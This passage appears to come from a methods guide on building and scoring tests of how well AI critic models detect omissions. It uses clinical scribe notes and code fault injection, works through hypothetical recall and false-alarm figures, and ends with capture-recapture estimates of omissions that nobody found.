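Fox and colleagues used the transcript of each consultation as the standard. Each required fact had to be a single statement supported by a quotation of up to 25 words from the transcript. For the account function, the quotation supporting the permission check would be the specification's second sentence.

Fox and colleagues then had a model audit each list in three passes. One pass checked that the transcript supported every entry, and another looked for trivial entries and missing important facts. The last looked for entries that could only have come from outside the transcript, such as from a clinician's note or prior knowledge of how AI scribes fail. A list written around known failures would mostly reward critics for catching those failures again.

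The original also has to contain everything on the list, which ordinary work rarely does. If the clean version is still missing an item, a critic that correctly reports the omission will be marked as raising a false alarm. Fox and colleagues therefore had a model repair the clinicians' notes before removing anything. Notes from the PriMock57 collection needed an average of 18.7 edits each. After the repairs, 17 of the 98 notes still failed the strictest check, and Fox and colleagues kept them with a record of the problem.

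Fox and colleagues graded each fact by what would happen if the note got it wrong. A fact is critical if the error could change what a competent doctor does next, or would remove a safeguard such as an allergy warning. It is supporting if the error only weakens the note as a record, and peripheral otherwise. A grader who can't decide between two grades chooses the lower one.

A clinician from outside the team applied this rubric to 12 findings from the companion census, matching the existing grade on nine and differing by one grade on the other three. Agreement on where "critical" begins was weaker. When a physician on the team blindly regraded ten facts that the pipeline had treated as critical, the physician rated only one as critical at first, and six after a second look with more context. All ten still mattered clinically. Because the boundary of the top grade is open to dispute, a test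 should report recall for every grade.

The tester grades items by importance before deleting any, so that the deletions can include items from every grade. An earlier version of Fox and colleagues' test had 281 flawed notes, of which 255 concerned critical facts and none concerned peripheral ones, so it could provide little evidence about whether detection depends on importance.

### Removing one fact from a note

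Clinical notes often repeat facts. Fox and colleagues located 1,791 candidate facts in the intact notes, and 574 of them (32%) appeared in more than one place. Among critical facts that a scribe could plausibly get wrong, the share was just over half. One model mapped every mention of each fact, and a model from a different family checked the map and corrected the entries for 419 facts (23%). A tester who relied on the first map would therefore have left many mentions behind or cut the wrong text.

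Fox and colleagues tried to remove a fact completely 126 times, and 71 of the resulting notes (56%) passed verification. The other 55 failed one or more of these checks:

| Check | Notes that failed it |
|---|---|
| The fact is gone from the whole note | 29 |
| The note reads as if it had never recorded the fact | 28 |
| Every other fact is still there | 18 |
| Each deleted passage stated the fact in question | 15 |

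Most of the failures in the last two rows came from trying to delete several facts together. Some deletions were based on a separate list of likely mistakes, where one entry could cover several things, such as a patient's past surgical and medical history. Removing everything in such an entry meant cutting passages that also recorded something else. A tester can avoid this by deleting only items that state one fact.

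If a deletion leaves visible traces, a critic may notice those instead of the missing item. In one note, deleting a clause left the text "onset Sunday evening.; nausea settling." A critic could flag that for its punctuation alone, so Fox and colleagues removed the stray full stop. McAleese and colleagues looked for similar giveaways in their planted bugs by training models to predict whether code had been tampered with. Small models did poorly, though larger ones did better. Some success is unavoidable in this check, because a model that finds the bug can use it as evidence of tampering.

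The model that verifies a removal should see only the edited note. When Fox and colleagues also supplied the transcript, the model rejected good removals because the fact still appeared in the transcript. They used two models from different families to verify removals and another model call to settle disagreements. The models disagreed on at least one check in 36 of the 126 attempts, most often over whether a surviving fragment still counted as the fact.

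The 71 notes that passed aren't a fair sample of possible omissions, because a fact is easier to remove cleanly if the note mentions it only once. Fox and colleagues therefore also made partial removals, which leave a trace of the fact, and 114 of 151 passed. Critics find partial removals harder, so the mix of complete and partial removals affects the overall score. A tester should label each copy by what remains of the fact and report the results separately.

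Such a test is fairly cheap to build. Fox and colleagues spent about $156 on model calls to map the facts, $7 to make the deletions and $34 to verify them.

### Deletions from code

Engineers already have tools that delete code. They use them for fault injection, which means planting faults in a system to see how well it copes. *ProFIPy* (Cotroneo, De Simone and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that searches a Python program for a pattern and replaces each match with a faulty version. One of its operators deletes a function call, and another deletes an `if` along with the statements it controls. Both imitate real bugs in OpenStack, a large open-source cloud platform, where programmers had forgotten to delete network resources or to check that a record was valid before using it.

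Here is a correct version of the account function:

```python
def delete_account(requester, account_id):
    if requester.id != account_id and not requester.is_admin:
        raise PermissionError
    accounts.delete(account_id)
```

Deleting the `if` and the `raise` produces the unchecked version. To make a matched commission flaw, the tester can change `!=` to `==`, which keeps the permission check but lets strangers through, as the unchecked version does. The altered check also locks out ordinary owners, so the match isn't exact, but it is closer than the wrong-record version, whose permission check is correct. The correct function serves as the clean twin for both. Without this matching, a critic might find more commission flaws simply because they are more serious or more obvious.

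ProFIPy's operator for deleting function calls removes a call only if the program doesn't use its result and other statements surround it. These conditions keep the code valid and make the deletions more like real bugs, but they also prevent the operator from creating some omissions. For example, it would skip the permission check in `allowed = may_delete(requester, account_id)` because the line stores the result.

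Operators of this kind usually come from studies of real faults. *Definition of Software Fault Emulation Operators* bases its set on an extensive collection of real faults and reports that a large share of them fall into well-defined classes. Cotroneo and colleagues took their operators from a set of 13 fault types, some involving wrong code and some missing code. Those types cover 60% of the bugs in a sample from open-source projects, so a test that used only them would not cover the other 40%.

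An operator can find code to delete but can't establish that the program needed it. De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, planted 43 ProFIPy faults of various types in OpenStack. The faulty code ran in 39 cases, but only 21 faults caused an observable failure. Some of the others may have been harmless, and some could do damage that the test run didn't trigger.

For every deletion, the tester needs a test that passes on the original and fails on the copy. For the account function, the test would try to delete an account as a user without permission and expect an error. It should run against the whole application, because a permission check elsewhere could make the deleted one redundant.

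Language models can propose deletions that no fixed pattern would match. De Rosa and colleagues also used two models, each told to inject a single realistic fault into a function. Automatic checks confirmed that the function had changed and was compatible with the right version of Python. They didn't confirm that the model had made exactly one change, or that the change affected what the function did. A test of omissions needs both checks, since a critic could otherwise get credit for spotting some other edit, or lose credit for passing code that works.

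### What reaches the critic

The critic should see the specification and one copy. If it also saw the original, it would only have to compare two texts, as in AbsenceBench. Less obvious clues can leak in through a unit test named after the deleted check, a comment that mentions it, or the version history. Guo and colleagues ran automated searches for leaked labels and construction details in their reviewers' prompts and found none, except in experiments that revealed such details on purpose.

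Before the real test, the tester also has to fix the critic's prompt and the score at which the critic counts as flagging a flaw. The tester should do this on a separate practice set of documents. Copies of one original share nearly all their text, so they should all go into either the practice set or the test set.

### Scoring the answers

Three rates describe how a critic responds to the copies:

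flag rate = copies with an omission that the critic flags ÷ all copies with an omission

false-alarm rate = clean twins that the critic flags ÷ all clean twins

named recall = copies in which the critic names the missing item ÷ all copies with an omission

The flag rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Fox and colleagues built a deliberately naive judge that checked a note against about 62 facts from the transcript and flagged any note that didn't fully cover them. It flagged 99.0% of the notes with omissions, but also 98.7% of the clean ones.

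For a worked example, suppose a tester collects 40 correct account-deletion functions from different programs. The tester makes one copy of each with the permission check deleted and another with the check altered, and keeps the original as the clean twin. A critic then reviews all 120 versions separately, with these results:

| Version | Reviewed | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check altered (commission) | 40 | 32 | 80% |
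| Check deleted (omission) | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Clean twin | 40 | 10 | 25% |

The critic flags commissions at a rate 55 percentage points above its false-alarm rate, but flags omissions at a rate only 5 points above it. A flag alone is therefore almost no evidence about whether the check is missing. If half the functions in a program lacked the check and half were sound, the critic would flag 12 functions that lacked it for every 10 sound ones, so only 55% of its flags would fall on functions with a missing check.

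The critic names the missing permission check in 8 of the 40 omission copies, so its named recall is 20%. It flagged four other copies but objected to something else, so those reports wouldn't lead anyone to restore the check.

The tester should decide in advance what counts as naming the item. "The function never confirms that the requester may delete this account" should count, and "consider adding more validation" shouldn't. Whoever applies this rule should also apply it to the critic's reports on the clean twins, without knowing which version each report concerns, because some critics flag permission checks in nearly every program. If this critic had wrongly reported a missing permission check in two of the 40 clean twins, the tester should compare its named recall of 20% with a baseline of 5%.

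Forty copies of each kind are too few to detect a small difference reliably. If we treat the copies as unrelated, the margin of error on the 5-point difference is about plus or minus 20 points, and the 95% range for named recall is roughly 10% to 35%. Reducing the margin on the difference to 5 points would require about 600 copies of each kind. Comparing versions within each trio can be more precise, because it removes differences between programs.

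If the critic can answer "uncertain", as Guo and colleagues' reviewers could, the cases where it does so should stay in the denominator. Otherwise a critic could raise its recall by answering "uncertain" on hard cases.

Recall by importance applies the same formulas within each grade. Fox and colleagues' pipeline flagged 60 of the 151 notes with critical omissions (39.7%) but only 12 of the 142 with less important ones (8.5%). Most of that difference is by design, since the pipeline flags a note only if a critical fact seems to be missing. When Fox and colleagues extended the rule to supporting facts, the pipeline flagged 59.0% of the notes with omissions but also 35.7% of the clean ones, because good notes often leave out supporting facts too.

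All the results so far in the worked example come from an open question. To measure closed-check recall, the tester would ask about each function, "Does this code confirm that the requester may delete the account?" Suppose the critic correctly answers "no" for 36 of the 40 omission copies and wrongly answers "no" for three of the clean twins. Its closed-check recall would be 90%, with a false-alarm rate of 7.5%. The critic can recognise the gap when asked about it but usually doesn't check for it unprompted, so the remedy would be a better list of things to check.

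If open and closed recall were both low, a list alone wouldn't help. The critic might not understand permission checks, or might not follow the code well enough to find them. Averaging the two results into one score would hide whether one or both were low.

### Deleted items and items nobody thought of

A deleted check differs slightly from one that nobody thought of, because whoever wrote it may have built other parts of the program around it, such as the `requester` input. A programmer who had never considered permission would probably have left out that input and any related tests and error messages.

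Natural omissions also tend to come in groups, while each copy in a deletion test lacks only one item. When Fox and colleagues ran their pipeline on notes from commercial scribes, it flagged an average of 2.0 facts as missing from each note, compared with 1.1 in the constructed notes. For these reasons, recall on deletions may be higher or lower than recall in ordinary work.

A tester can measure a critic's recall for missing items by running it on natural omissions that were discovered after the work was finished. Failed tests are one source of these omissions, and Guo and colleagues used them to label their coding agents' patches. Such tests reveal only missing behaviour that a program can check, so they won't catch a missing warning in a manual or a missing control in an experiment. The collection also depends on which agent did the work, since a more capable agent will leave fewer omissions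 and probably different ones.

Bug fixes that only add code are another source of test cases. De Rosa and colleagues describe PyResBugs, a collection of 5,007 bugs that reached users of open-source Python projects. It pairs each faulty function with its corrected version. A tester could keep the pairs in which the correction only adds lines, and use the corrected function as the clean twin.

This selection would contain only omissions that somebody noticed and considered worth fixing. Because the collection pairs two versions of the same function, it can't include a function that nobody wrote. The add-only rule also excludes a missing condition if the programmer added it by rewriting an existing line. A critic may also have seen public fixes during training. De Rosa and colleagues checked that their fine-tuning data contained neither the functions they targeted nor the fixes for them, but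 outsiders usually can't run this check on a commercial model.

Incident reports overrepresent omissions that caused visible harm. A missing permission check would appear in a report only after somebody had deleted the wrong account and an investigator had traced the cause. Silent failures are less likely to lead to a report. De Rosa and colleagues give the example of an OpenStack request to attach a storage volume, which can return a success message even though the volume is unusable. Earlier experiments had detected such failures only by checking the system's state separately. Hindsight may also lead investigators to list a safeguard as missing because it would have prevented the accident, even if no standard required it at the time.

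Documents with natural omissions, such as clinical notes, usually have no matching version that includes the missing item, and even complete notes are hard to find for comparison. According to Fox and colleagues, the share of notes in *One note in three* with something to report rose from 27.8% to 96.5% when the reviewers used a more lenient standard for upholding findings. A tester who used the notes with nothing to report as clean examples would get very different false-alarm rates under the two standards.

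These sources have different biases, so it is reassuring if a critic does about equally well on all of them and on deletions of similar importance. If it does much worse on the natural omissions, the deletions are probably too easy. But all of the sources contain only omissions that a person or a test eventually detected.

### Estimating how many omissions are on no list

Capture-recapture, the two-reviewer method described in the section on human reviewers, gives a rough estimate of how many omissions nobody has found. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, catch a second group, and see how many of that group already have marks. Here, each expert's review serves as one round of catching.

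Suppose two experts separately review the same program. One finds 12 omissions, the other finds 10, and six are the same. The second expert found half of the first expert's 12, so the second expert's 10 are probably about half of the total. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together the experts found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different omissions, so about four are still unfound.

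With numbers this small, the estimate is fragile. It would be 24 if the experts had five omissions in common and 17 if they had seven. The experts also have to describe their findings precisely enough for someone to tell whether two reports concern the same omission.

Shared blind spots are a more serious problem because they lower the estimate. The method assumes that the experts work independently and that, for a given expert, every omission is equally easy to find. If the program really had 30 omissions, two such experts who found 12 and 10 would be expected to have four in common. Experts with similar training tend to look for and miss the same things, which could easily raise the overlap to six and lower the estimate to 20. Experts with different specialities can raise the estimate instead. If one looked mainly at security and the other at accessibility, they might have few findings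 in common even if they had found nearly everything between them.

Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested several versions of the method on inspections of requirements documents with a known number of planted defects. The estimates tended to be too low and were inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. With three, even one of the better versions typically underestimated the number of defects by 27%. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, argue that such models also need testing on natural defects before anyone relies on them in real projects. They ran such a test on requirements documents from a university course.

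Briand and colleagues recommend a method called the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, with *k* experts,

estimated total = omissions found by anyone + (*k* − 1) ÷ *k* × omissions found by exactly one expert.

In the example, ten omissions were found by only one expert, so the estimate is 16 + ½ × 10 = 21. Omissions found by only one expert raise the estimate because a large number of them suggests that more remain. The formula can't account for omissions that no expert would think of.

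The estimated total can at least put a range on a critic's recall. Suppose a critic finds eight of the 16 known omissions, an apparent recall of 50%. If there are 20 omissions in all, its true recall is between 8 ÷ 20 and 12 ÷ 20, or 40% to 60%, depending on how many of the four unknown ones it finds. If there are 30, the range is 27% to 73%.
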